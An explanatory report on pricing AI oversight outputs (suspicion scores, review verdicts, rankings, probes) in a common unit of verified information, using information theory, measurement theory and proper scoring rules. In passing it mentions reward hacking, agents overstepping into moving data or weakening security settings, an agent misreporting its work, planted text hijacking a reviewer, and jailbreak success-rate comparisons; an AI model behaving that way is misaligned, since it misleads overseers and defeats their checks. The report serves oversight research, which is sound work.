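# Can probabilities, verdicts, rankings and models from AI oversight be priced in one unit of verified information?

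## What do oversight processes produce, and what would a unit of verified information be?

AI oversight means checking what an AI system does. It includes reading the code a system has written, approving or blocking the actions it proposes, grading its answers and looking inside it for signs of trouble. People do some of this work and other AI systems do the rest. In this report, an oversight process is any procedure that examines an AI system's output or behaviour and reports on it.

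Oversight processes produce reports in different forms, which makes them hard to compare. One monitor returns a number between 0 and 100, a code reviewer accepts or rejects code, a contractor ranks two answers by preference, and a research team may hand over a detector that others can go on running. A developer with a limited budget has to choose among these, and would like to compare their cost per unit of verified information, as shoppers compare food by price per kilo. But there is no accepted unit of verified information, and it isn't obvious that there could be one. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) found no universal agreement on what counts as a valid measure of information even for ordinary statistical experiments.

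### Four output types

The first output type is a probability. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on using weaker models to monitor stronger ones, has a monitor read the record of an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools) and return a suspicion score from 0 to 100. A score of 0 means certainty that the agent did nothing suspicious, 50 means having no idea, and 100 means certainty that it did something unacceptable. The monitor may treat the score as the probability that the agent behaved inappropriately, but its instructions also tell it to consider what malicious consequences an unauthorised effect could have and to set the score accordingly. The score can therefore be only a rough probability, because it may reflect how harmful an act could be as well as how likely it is that the agent misbehaved.

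A verdict is a pass or a fail. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four open-source maintainers review 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) and either accept each one or request changes. Automated processes also issue verdicts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate AI agent at OpenAI that approves or denies a coding agent's requests to act outside its sandbox, the restricted environment in which it normally works. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review, and the reviewing agent approved 713 and denied 7.

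Rankings put items in order, and the shortest ranking compares two. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), such comparisons are the most common feedback in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's evaluations of its outputs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted bugs into code and then ranked written critiques of the altered code. A ranking does not show how much better one item is than another. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an evaluator always values action A at 1, and values action B at 10 in 40% of cases and, having overlooked its merit, at 0 in the other 60%. B is worth 4 on average, but comparisons will favour A because it wins more often.

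The last type is a model of how the checked system behaves, defined broadly to include proofs and written explanations. A familiar example is a reward model, which developers train to imitate human evaluations so that it can score new outputs by itself. A more recent example comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which is earning a high score by cheating the test, and describes probes that detect it. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Unlike a verdict, which applies to a single case, a probe or a reward model can be used repeatedly, including on cases nobody had thought of when they built it.

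These types are routinely converted into one another. Comparisons are used to train a reward model, the reward model produces scores, and a threshold turns a score into a verdict. A single organisation can also use several types at once. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that begins with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and finally human response. Anyone deciding which of those layers should get the next million dollars is comparing unlike outputs, even without a common unit.

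### Why anyone would want a common price

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris (2024) argued for thinking about oversight in terms of budgets. Scalable oversight is the problem of assessing whether an AI's actions are good, using methods that still work when the AI is very capable. Shlegeris focuses on an AI that takes so many actions that nobody has time to understand them all, though a person could understand any one of them given enough time. He considers this situation more central than the one people usually discuss, in which no human could understand the AI's actions. When time is the constraint, better methods improve the quality of oversight that a given budget allows.

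In practice a developer has to set a budget per action, and the budget determines how subtle a problem the checks can catch. In an example from the discussion under the post, an AI adds a feature to a code base, and a reviewer has to rate the pull request and decide whether it is actively harmful, for instance because it opens a security hole. Doing this properly may mean understanding the surrounding code, the tests the AI added and the full record of what the AI did, and a larger budget lets the reviewer read more of this material.

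Shlegeris acknowledges a limit to the argument. Some actions are so subtle that overseeing just one would exceed the AI project's entire budget, and for those "too expensive" and "impossible" mean the same thing. He is thinking mainly of the first very powerful systems, which he doesn't expect to be that much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would go undetected if the whole project's budget were spent checking it, but very plausible that it would go undetected on a realistic budget. This is a judgement about future systems, and he offers no measurement to support it.

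Still, companies already ration oversight in roughly this way. *How we monitor internal coding agents* describes an AI monitor that covers 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, while people review only the higher-severity cases, within 30 minutes. A newer monitoring system for the company's riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute used by whatever it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Researchers who build monitors have also begun to publish prices. *Training deliberative monitors for black box scheming* plots its monitors' performance against their cost per 1,000 evaluations.

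Developers can measure the cost of oversight reasonably well, but they have no unit for its quality. They can use a price per 1,000 evaluations to compare two monitors that do the same job and answer in the same form, but not to choose between 1,000 suspicion scores and 50 expert verdicts. Shlegeris suggests that training very powerful models might call for far fewer and much more expensive labels than developers use today. By "labels" he means whatever the oversight process produces, such as rewards or preferences between actions. To trade many cheap labels for a few expensive ones of another type, a developer needs to know how much each contributes. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* treats oversight as a game, gives the overseer and the overseen system Elo scores (the rating system of competitive chess), and derives the probability that oversight succeeds. This method rates the two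 players but doesn't measure the value of a particular report.

A price per unit of verified information would not account for delay. Shlegeris distinguishes throughput, how many labels a budget buys, from latency, how long they take to arrive. An agent that has to wait for a risky action to be reviewed sits idle, however cheap the review is.

### Bits, priors and posteriors

Information theory, which grew out of Claude Shannon's 1948 work, has a standard way of measuring information. The following invented example of a coin shows how it works.

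Someone tosses a fair coin and covers it with a hand. The state is the fact at issue, here heads or tails. The prior is the probability that an observer gives to each possible state before any report comes in, which is one half for each side. Entropy measures how much uncertainty that leaves. For a state X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and for the fair coin it comes to 1 bit. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers were equally likely. A coin weighted to land heads three times in four has an entropy of only 0.811 bits, because the observer could already guess the result fairly well.

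Now a witness with poor eyesight peeks under the hand and calls out a side. The witness is right three times in four, whichever way the coin fell. On hearing "heads", the observer of the fair coin moves from the prior to a posterior, the probability revised in the light of the report, which is now three quarters for heads. The remaining entropy is 0.811 bits, so the call has removed 0.189 bits. A call of "tails" would have removed the same amount. Mutual information is this reduction averaged over all the reports that might come. With Y for the report and p(y) for the probability of receiving the particular report y,

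I(X;Y) = H(X) − Σ p(y) H(X | Y = y)

where H(X | Y = y) is the entropy that remains once report y has come in.

The average matters because a single report can leave the observer less certain than before. When the witness calls "tails" on the weighted coin, the prior favours heads by three to one and the call favours tails by three to one. The observer ends up at one half, with 1 bit of uncertainty, up from 0.811. This is a correct update, because the call gave the observer a good reason to stop leaning towards heads. Averaged over both possible calls, the witness still removes 0.143 bits of uncertainty. This average is the mutual information, which can never fall below zero.

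The figure of 0.143 is lower than 0.189, even though the witness's eyesight has not changed, because the amount of information depends on the prior as well as on the witness. A monitor tested on an even mix of good and bad behaviour can therefore deliver much less information per report where bad behaviour is rare, even with the same error rates.

A witness who always calls the wrong side provides one bit, as much as a perfect witness, because anyone who knows about the habit can reverse the call. People who are unaware of it will be misled every time.

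### Claimed and verified information

Suppose the witness with poor eyesight adds "I'm certain" to every call. An observer who believed this would conclude that each call removed the whole bit of uncertainty. Someone who compared a few thousand calls with the uncovered coin would find that each call removed about 0.189 bits on average. The whole bit is claimed information. Verified information is the reduction in uncertainty that a report gives, as confirmed against ground truth. Ground truth is the correct answer as established by a procedure that people accept as settling the question.

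Claimed and verified information can differ even when everyone is trying to do a good job. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people checking the work of an agent that operates a web browser. In an early session, the agent reported in its log that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed it, but the cart held two. The team later designed a new interface for reviewing the agent's work and tested it with 12 participants. They found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but the effect on accuracy was negligible, at 0.18. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the sample is small. The pattern would still be bad for a buyer, because as checks get faster and reviewers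 more confident, a price based on what reviewers believe they have learned falls while the verified information per check stays about the same.

Expert verdicts do not automatically count as ground truth either. The METR team also gave its maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without telling them which patches came from people. The maintainers accepted about 68%. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* acknowledges that some of the gap comes from the setting, since the reviewers lacked their usual automated tests and the issues were old. But the project's past decision and the maintainer's new one still differ on almost a third of the patches, and for each of those, at most one of the two decisions can be ground truth, and possibly neither is.

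To measure verified information, an evaluator needs cases whose answer is known independently of the process being tested, and one way to get them is to create them. The contractors in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* knew of at least one bug in each tampered program because they had put it there. Trębacz and colleagues tested their approving agent on synthetic cases and found that it denied 90.3% of those in which a coding agent was overeager (moving data it shouldn't, say, or weakening security settings) and 99.3% of those in which planted text tried to hijack it. The 99.1% approval rate on real traffic doesn't by itself show how informative the verdicts are, because a process that approved 99.1% of requests at random would have the same rate and its verdicts would carry no information. Together, the share of dangerous cases denied and the share of ordinary ones approved help estimate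 both kinds of error, provided the ordinary requests are almost all harmless and the synthetic dangers resemble real ones.

Testing a reviewer on known issues does not verify its new findings. OpenAI runs an automated reviewer on every internal pull request, and *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) measured how many known issues it recovers as its computing budget grows. It recovered a large share even on a small budget. But because the test set held only issues that people had already identified, the evaluation could not show whether new findings from a larger budget were correct. Until people check them, those findings are claimed information, though they may be the most valuable result of the extra computing.

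### Candidate units

Four quantities have a reasonable claim to be the unit.

- Bits: the mutual information between report and state, with the error rates taken from ground truth.
- Score gain: how much a forecaster's average score improves with the report, under a scoring rule that makes it best to state one's true belief.
- Label equivalents: the number of ground-truth labels that would give the same precision as a set of cheaper reports.
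- Decision payoff: the gain in expected payoff from deciding with the report instead of without it.

Statisticians have long faced the choice between the first and the last of these. In 1956, Lindley used Shannon's work to define a measure of the information in an experiment, starting from a prior. He meant it for situations where the aim is to gain knowledge about the world and no decision depends on the result. Other statisticians included the decision-maker's utilities in the measure along with the probabilities. DeGroot, in *Changes in Utility as Information*, argued that the two approaches are less distinct than they first appear.

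People who run oversight in production tend to think in payoffs. The automated reviewer at OpenAI should raise a finding, in the view of Trębacz and colleagues, when the expected benefit outweighs the expected cost, and they write this as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

This formula can give a negative value to a correct remark about a typo in someone's private notebook, because the remark isn't worth the interruption even if it is news to the author. A measure in bits can't reflect that judgement. But the formula requires figures for the harm done by a missed bug and by a false alarm, and these differ between teams, so a price in payoffs that suits one buyer may mean little to another.

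### Ten code changes

An invented example that can be worked through by hand lets us compare the candidates on equal terms. An AI system has submitted ten code changes. Each is defective with probability one half, independently of the others, so there are 1,024 equally likely patterns of sound and defective changes, and the buyer starts with 10 bits of uncertainty. Four oversight processes are available to the buyer.

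| Process | Report | Reliability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Pass or fail for each change | Right 90% of the time, on sound and defective changes alike | 10 dollars per change |
| Probability | A probability of defect for each change | Settles half the changes with certainty and reports 0.5 on the rest | 10 dollars per change |
| Ranking | All ten changes in order | Every defective change stands above every sound one, with no mark where the line falls | 10 dollars per change |
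| Reusable checker (a model) | Pass or fail for any change, now or later | Right 80% of the time, on sound and defective changes alike | 1,000 dollars once |

The verdict process and the checker make their errors independently from one change to the next. When the probability process settles a change, it reports 0 or 1 and is never wrong. Whether it settles a change is independent of whether the change is defective. Within the ranking, the order among the defective changes is arbitrary, and so is the order among the sound ones. If all ten changes were defective, the ranking would look the same as it does when five are.

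The example is simpler than real oversight. Defects do not usually occur in half of all changes, they cluster by author and by module, and a reviewer who misses one bug is likely to miss related ones. The example also assumes that somebody eventually establishes beyond dispute whether each of the ten changes was defective, but buyers often lack this information in practice.

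## What must hold before different outputs can share a unit?

A grocer can price flour and rice by the kilo because a balance shows which of any two bags is heavier, and two bags together weigh the sum of their separate weights. Measurement theory, which goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz in 1887 and Otto Hölder in 1901, studies which facts of this kind must hold before numbers can represent an attribute. Helmholtz and Hölder had lengths and weights in mind, and their successors added loudness and preference. Oversight reports are a new case for the theory, so the examples below that apply it to reviewers and code changes are invented.

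### Numbers that mirror facts

The most influential version is the representational theory of measurement. It starts, as Luce and Suppes explain in *Representational Measurement Theory*, from an empirical structure, meaning a set of objects together with the relations that people can observe among them. With rods, an observer can lay two side by side to see which is longer, and can also lay two end to end to make a new rod. Measuring length means finding a function f that gives every rod a positive number such that

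f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when a is at least as long as b

f(a ∘ b) = f(a) + f(b)

where a ∘ b is the rod made by joining a and b. The theory then has two problems to solve for any attribute. One is whether such a function exists at all. The other is how many there are, and for rods Helmholtz had the answer: any two differ only by a positive factor, as metres and inches do.

The second problem matters more for prices. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing empirical information.

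| Scale | Changes that do no harm | What survives them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Same or different | Types of mineral |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Order | Hardness by scratch test |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | Order and ratios of differences | Degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Ratios | Weight, length, duration |

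Counts and probabilities are stricter still, since they have a natural unit and allow no change. Stevens added the rule that a claim about measured values is meaningful only if every harmless change leaves its truth unchanged. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, warn that nobody has fully worked out when this rule is an adequate test of meaning, but it gives a clear answer for prices.

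Suppose process A scores 40 points of information for 100 dollars and process B scores 10 points for 50 dollars.

| Version of the points | Price per point, A | Price per point, B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.50 dollars | 5.00 dollars |
| All multiplied by 10 | 0.25 dollars | 0.50 dollars |
| 50 added to all | 1.11 dollars | 0.83 dollars |

In the first two rows, A costs half as much per point as B. If the points form only an interval scale, the third row describes the same facts equally well, but in that row B costs less per point. So the claim "A costs half as much per unit as B" needs a ratio scale or a stricter one.

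The points in the third row went wrong because someone moved the zero. This is less of a problem for information, because information is a difference between two states of knowledge, and a difference has a true zero even when the underlying scale does not. For example, the ratio of two Celsius temperatures is meaningless, but a rise of ten degrees is twice a rise of five. A report that would read the same whatever the state of the code adds zero information, whether the buyer counts bits, forecast scores, labels or payoffs.

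A true zero isn't enough, though, because two measures can share a zero and rank two witnesses the same way, yet disagree about the ratio between them. For the fair coin, a perfect witness provides 1 bit and the witness who is right three times in four provides 0.189, so the perfect witness provides 5.3 times as much. Another measure is the squared error of the probability the observer gives to heads. The expected error is 0.25 before any call. A call by the imperfect witness lowers it to 0.1875, and a call by the perfect witness lowers it to zero, a reduction only four times as large.

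An output's form also doesn't determine the type of scale on which its information can be measured. A ranking of code changes is ordinal, but the amount of information in it need not be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, for example, the scratch test for hardness only puts minerals in order, while other methods of measuring hardness give ratio scales. The scale type depends on both the attribute and the procedure for measuring it, and two kinds of procedure can lead towards a ratio scale.

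### Adding reports together

Extensive measurement uses an operation that combines two objects, such as joining rods or putting weights on one pan. Hölder found axioms under which the numbers assigned to objects add when the objects are combined, and form a ratio scale. Narens and Luce give a version with six axioms, each of which has a counterpart for reports if combining two reports means giving both to the same buyer.

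| Axiom | What it demands of rods | What it would demand of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Any two rods compare, and comparisons never run in a circle | Any two reports compare in how much they tell the buyer |
| Associativity | Grouping makes no difference when three rods are joined | Grouping makes no difference to what the buyer learns |
| Monotonicity | Joining the same rod to two others keeps their order | Adding the same report to two others keeps their order |
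| Positivity | A joined rod is longer than either part | Two reports tell more than either alone |
| Solvability | If one rod is longer than another, some third rod is short enough to fit in the gap | However close two reports are, some report is weak enough to fit between them |
| Archimedean | Enough copies of a short rod outreach any long one | Enough runs of a weak process outdo any single report |

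Associativity holds for a reader who updates by the rules of probability, though it may not hold for a tired human reviewer. Solvability is easy to satisfy because adding noise to a report can make it as weak as needed.

Positivity fails when a buyer runs the same deterministic test suite twice on the same code, because the second run adds no information. Similarly, mixing two volumes of gas at the same temperature doesn't make the gas hotter.

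Monotonicity fails too. Suppose one reviewer settles changes 1 to 6 of the ten code changes without error, and another does the same for changes 7 to 10. The first report removes 6 bits of uncertainty and the second removes 4, so the first is worth more. But if the buyer already has a perfect report on changes 1 to 6, adding the first leaves the total at 6 bits, while adding the second brings it to 10. Rods don't have this problem, because a rod keeps its length when laid next to another of the same length.

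Mutual information has an exact rule for combining reports. For a state X and reports Y and Z,

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y)

where the last term is the average information that Z gives to someone who already has Y. The rule always holds, but the last term usually differs from what Z would have provided alone. If two witnesses to one coin toss are each right three times in four and err independently, they provide 0.332 bits between them, less than twice 0.189, which is 0.377. They provide less still if they tend to err on the same tosses, as judges with common blind spots do.

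Reports can also give more information together than the sum of what each gives alone. Suppose one function in a code change passes a length to another, and the change is defective exactly when one uses feet and the other uses metres. Each function independently uses either unit with equal probability. A report on either function's unit alone gives zero bits about whether the change is defective, but both reports together settle the question and so give one bit. The ranking in the ten-change example has a milder form of this property, since only four perfect checks are needed to settle all ten changes once the ranking is known.

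Measurement theorists have faced a similar problem with probabilities, which add up only for events that cannot both happen and never exceed one. Narens and Luce describe a solution, which is to define the combining operation only for some pairs. The same approach works for reports if the buyer combines only those about separate and independent facts. The ten changes and the verdict process satisfy this condition, so ten verdicts on ten different changes carry exactly ten times the information of one. But the condition excludes second opinions, which are among the most common things a developer buys, and it fails where defects cluster.

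The order axiom poses a deeper problem, because reports have no equivalent of laying two rods side by side, a comparison anyone can repeat. Suppose one perfect witness reports on a single fair coin, while five witnesses, each right three times in four, report on five separate fair coins. Measured in bits, the perfect witness provides more information, 1 against 0.944. Measured by the reduction in expected squared error, the five witnesses provide more, 0.3125 against 0.25. Both measures add up across separate coins, so the other axioms don't determine which to use. Someone has to define "more informative" before the theory can turn it into a scale.

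### Trade-offs instead of addition

Many physicists and philosophers once held that measurement from first principles always needed an operation of addition. In 1940, a majority of a British Association for the Advancement of Science committee declared such measurement impossible in psychology because nobody could find a way to add sensations. In 1964, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey set out conjoint measurement, which showed that an operation of addition isn't always necessary. Their method needs two attributes that jointly produce an effect, and an observer who can put the effects in order. For example, one can build scales for temperature and pressure by observing how the volume of a gas changes with them, without already having a way to measure volume.

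In oversight, the attributes might be the reviewer's skill and the time allowed. Suppose a developer tries nine combinations of these on code with known bugs and ranks the resulting reports from 1 (worst) to 9 (best) by whatever standard it cares about.

| First developer | Ten minutes | One hour | One day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Engineer | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Expert | 5 | 6 | 9 |

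The first axiom to check is independence, which requires that the reviewers rank in the same order at every time allowance, and that the time allowances rank in the same order for every reviewer. This table satisfies it because the ranks rise along every row and down every column.

Double cancellation compares steps between reviewers with steps between times. In the table, a novice with an hour (3) beats an engineer with ten minutes (2), so the extra fifty minutes outweigh the step from novice to engineer. An engineer with a day (8) beats an expert with an hour (6), so going from an hour to a day outweighs the step from engineer to expert. Going from ten minutes to a day should therefore outweigh the step from novice to expert. If a, b and c stand for the three reviewers and x, y and z for the three times, then a + y > b + x and b + z > c + y together imply a + z > c + x, because b and y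 cancel. The table agrees, because a novice with a day (7) beats an expert with ten minutes (5). All nine ranks can be reproduced by adding a number for the reviewer to a number for the time, for example 0, 2 and 7 for the reviewers and 0, 4 and 12 for the times.

Another developer gets different results.

| Second developer | Ten minutes | One hour | One day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1 | 3 | 4 |
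| Engineer | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Expert | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Independence still holds, and so do both premises, because 3 beats 2 and 8 beats 7. But a novice with a day now ranks 4, below an expert with ten minutes at 6. No choice of numbers for skill and time gives sums in this order. This could happen simply because novices run out of things to look for after an hour.

Independence could also fail. An automated reviewer might beat a person when both have ten minutes and lose when both have a day, so which is better depends on the time allowed. Still, these axioms are practical because they require only an ordering, and a developer with enough known bugs could test them.

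Passing the tests doesn't yet give a price per unit because this route, as Narens and Luce describe it, leads to interval scales, which have no fixed zero. Adding a column for no time to fix the zero would break independence, because a reviewer with no time finds nothing, expert or not, and the column's three entries would tie. Information then looks more like a product of skill and time than a sum. Logarithms turn the product back into a sum wherever time is above zero, but the resulting scale leaves open an exponent as well as a unit. Squaring every value would fit the same comparisons equally well, but "twice as much" would become "four times as much". Narens and Luce point out that classical physics has many such scales, which physicists treat as ratio scales by choosing the exponents. A developer could do the same, but the choice would be a convention, and prices per unit would depend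 on it.

### A unit, a comparison and a currency

A buyer can often choose between two reports without measuring them in a common unit. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Ruth Chang calls two items incommensurable if no cardinal unit can measure the value of both, and incomparable if no relation such as "better than" or "equally good" holds between them. Incomparable items must be incommensurable, but incommensurable items can still be comparable. Justice and mercy may share no unit, yet a state policy of proportional punishment does more for political legitimacy than a parking attendant's merciful decision not to write a ticket. Similarly, a developer may be sure that it learns more about a security hole from a working exploit than from a vague suspicion score, without knowing how many times more.

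Chang also argues that comparisons need a covering consideration, the respect in which one thing is better than another. Chalk and cheese, for example, can be compared on taste. Likewise, "more informative" is incomplete until the buyer specifies what the information is about and what would count as knowing more. Bits and squared error gave different results for the five witnesses because they differ on what counts as knowing more.

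Sometimes even comparison seems to fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" more strictly, for pairs in which neither item is better and the two aren't equally good. It describes Joseph Raz's example of a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would beat the musical one, but it doesn't seem to. A developer might feel the same about 50 expert verdicts and a reusable probe, even after the probe is slightly improved. If the argument is sound, such a pair has no exact exchange rate. Chang thinks that some such pairs are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Other philosophers attribute the hesitation to vague language or missing knowledge. For oversight, missing knowledge seems the likelier explanation, because the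 developer seldom knows which failures the probe will encounter.

A developer can always create a common unit by decree, for example by counting one expert verdict as twenty suspicion scores. Many respectable units began as agreements, and some, such as choosing metres over feet, leave every ratio of lengths unchanged. The physicist Ernst Mach described a choice with larger consequences, that of a standard thermometer fluid. Different fluids expand at rates that are not proportional to one another, and until people settle on a standard, there is no fact about which rises in temperature are equal. Counting one verdict as twenty scores is a choice of Mach's kind. It makes the budget add up, and money could serve as such a currency too, but a statement that one process costs half as much per unit as another then depends on the decree as well as on the processes.

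Experiments can partly check such decrees. Percy Bridgman held that a quantity is only the operations used to measure it, but he accepted that two methods could share a name if their results agreed within experimental error. He wanted experiments to confirm this agreement before anyone extended the quantity to a new domain. A developer could likewise measure the same monitors in bits and in label equivalents, on cases where both methods work, and check whether the ratios between the monitors' scores are the same in both units.

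### Scale types in AI evaluation

Researchers who test AI systems have only recently begun to ask these questions. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) says the field has "largely incommensurable practices and incomparable results". He classes leaderboard positions as ordinal, a hypothetical capability score from a statistical model of test answers as interval, and training time, energy use and parameter counts as ratio. So the cost side of pricing oversight already has a ratio scale. Perrier also allows that a single scale of capability may not exist, because one system can be better at some tasks and worse at others. His paper outlines a research programme but doesn't yet offer a scale.

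Some groups have tried to build a common scale. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object that an average benchmark score depends on the benchmark as much as on the system. A model that solves 79.8% of a set of mathematics problems may still fail an easy one, and the average would not show this. They wrote rubrics that rate a task on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, where zero means no demand. They then had a language model apply the rubrics to 16,108 test items. Predictions of success on new items were more accurate when based on these ratings than when based on the item's text alone, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks.

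Combining ten simple additions into one exercise, and marking it right only if all ten are right, makes it much harder than a single addition but demands no more quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues therefore track a task's volume separately.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, anchor these levels to people. If a share p of the world's population could solve an item, its level is −log p, to a base B that they estimate for each capability. They compare this with James Watt's horsepower, which made a mill and a light bulb measurable in the same unit, and they treat the levels as ratio scales. With a base of 10, an item that one person in a hundred can solve is at level 2, twice as high as an item that one in ten can solve, which is at level 1. But the rule of thumb they attribute to the earlier framework adds half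 a level to each, which puts the items at 2.5 and 1.5 and changes the ratio. So the ratios depend on the convention, a sensible one, of placing zero where everybody succeeds. They also depend on the estimates of p, which a language model extrapolated from the people who took each test to the whole world.

Two results can be on the same numerical scale without being comparable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue this about red teaming, in which people or AI systems attack a model to draw out undesirable behaviour. Attack success rates are all proportions with a true zero, but comparing two of them can support a claim that one system is safer or one attack stronger only if two further conditions hold. The underlying quantities must be ones that it makes sense to compare, which the researchers call conceptual coherence, and the measured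 rates must be valid measurements of those quantities.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that one published comparison fails the first condition. That study reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own attack and 0.31 for a rival. For its own attack, it sampled 392 responses to each harmful request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted a success if the judge approved it. It sampled only one response per request for the rival. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each request 50 times, with no attack, to one model from a different study and reached a success rate of 0.83. The best of that study's 17 attacks had reached 0.88, though with a somewhat different judge. A developer who compares monitors by problems caught per thousand dollars can make the same mistake if one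 monitor checks each action many times and the other checks it only once.

Judges can violate the second condition even when both systems face the same test. In an example that Chouldechova and colleagues give, two systems each give way to half of all attacks, and a judge is right 80% of the time on both. The judge reports a success rate of 0.60 for one and 0.46 for the other. This happens because equal accuracy can hide different errors. If a judge recognises a share t of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures, and the true rate is α, the expected reported rate is

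t α + f (1 − α)

In the example, t = 0.90 and f = 0.30 for the first system, and t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 for the second. Subtracting f from the reported rate and dividing the result by t − f removes the distortion, giving 0.5 for both systems. But this requires measuring the judge's error rates on each system separately against ground truth, and Chouldechova and colleagues find that jailbreaking studies rarely assess these rates, let alone report them.

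## How much information is in a probability or a verdict?

A single outcome rarely proves a probability wrong. If a monitor gives a code change a 70% chance of being defective and the change turns out to be sound, 70% may still have been the right estimate. Weather forecasting handles this problem by scoring each forecast once the outcome is known and judging forecasters by their average score over many cases. The same method covers verdicts with some extra work.

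### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule assigns points to a stated probability based on the actual outcome. Some obvious rules reward exaggeration. Suppose a reviewer believes that a change is defective with probability 0.7, and her score is the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she states 0.7, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, but if she states 1, it is 0.70. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no statement has a better expected score than one's true belief, and strictly proper if every other statement has a worse one.

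The two best-known strictly proper rules are the logarithmic score and the Brier score. For a stated probability r that a change is defective, they give these points:

| Rule | If the change is defective | If the change is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | log₂ r | log₂(1 − r) |
| Brier | −(1 − r)² | −r² |

The best possible score is zero under both rules. It takes one line to show that honesty pays under the Brier score. Someone who believes p and states r expects to lose

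p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The reviewer can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when r equals p. The expected logarithmic score is p log₂ r + (1 − p) log₂(1 − r). Its slope in r has the same sign as p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), so the score rises until r reaches p and then falls.

A buyer who applies these rules has to treat every number as a probability, but the suspicion scores in *Back to Basics* may also reflect how harmful an act could be. Any score raised for that reason will lose points as a forecast.

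All proper rules have the same structure. As *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts, McCarthy described it in 1956 for cases with finitely many outcomes, and later work extended the result. Let G(p) be the score that someone who believes p can expect from saying so. For yes/no questions, Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous form of a result by Savage. Technicalities aside, a rule is proper exactly when G is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards like a bowl, and the scores are

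S(r, defective) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

S(r, sound) = G(r) − rG′(r)

where G′ is the slope of G. These are the heights, at 1 and at 0, of the straight line that touches the bowl at r. Someone who believes p but states r expects the height of that line at p. A bowl never dips below a line that touches it from underneath, so stating r can't beat stating p. For the logarithmic score, G(p) is minus the entropy, and for the Brier score it is −p(1 − p). Any other convex curve would also give a proper rule.

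### From scores to bits

The logarithmic score leads directly to mutual information. Before a report arrives, an observer can only state the prior p(x), and scores log₂ p(x) if x turns out to be the true state. After report y, the observer states the posterior p(x | y) instead and gains

log₂ p(x | y) − log₂ p(x)

The average gain weights each pair of state and report by how often it occurs. The first term averages to minus the entropy that remains after the report, and the second adds the entropy of the prior. The average gain is therefore H(X) − Σ p(y) H(X | Y = y), which is the mutual information.

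We can check this with the witness who is right about a fair coin three times in four. An observer who raises the probability of the side the witness calls from 0.5 to 0.75 gains log₂(0.75/0.5) = 0.585 points when the call is right and loses 1 point when it is wrong. The average gain is 0.189 points, which matches the number of bits found earlier.

For reports that come as probabilities, the average gain in logarithmic score is a practical measure of verified information. A buyer can calculate it by collecting forecasts, waiting for ground truth and averaging the gains, without any theory of how the forecaster works. Computing mutual information from its formula requires already knowing the probabilities. The average gain equals the mutual information only if the stated probabilities are accurate.

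### What miscalibration costs

A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time. Suppose the verdict process from the ten code changes, which is right 90% of the time, labeled every verdict "99% sure". A buyer who believed the label would gain 0.986 points on each correct verdict and lose 5.64 on each wrong one.

| Stated confidence | Average gain in bits |
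|---|---|
| 90% | 0.531 |
| 99% | 0.323 |
| 99.9% | 0.002 |
| 99.99% | −0.329 |

The verdicts are the same in every row. At 99.99%, the buyer would have scored better by ignoring them.

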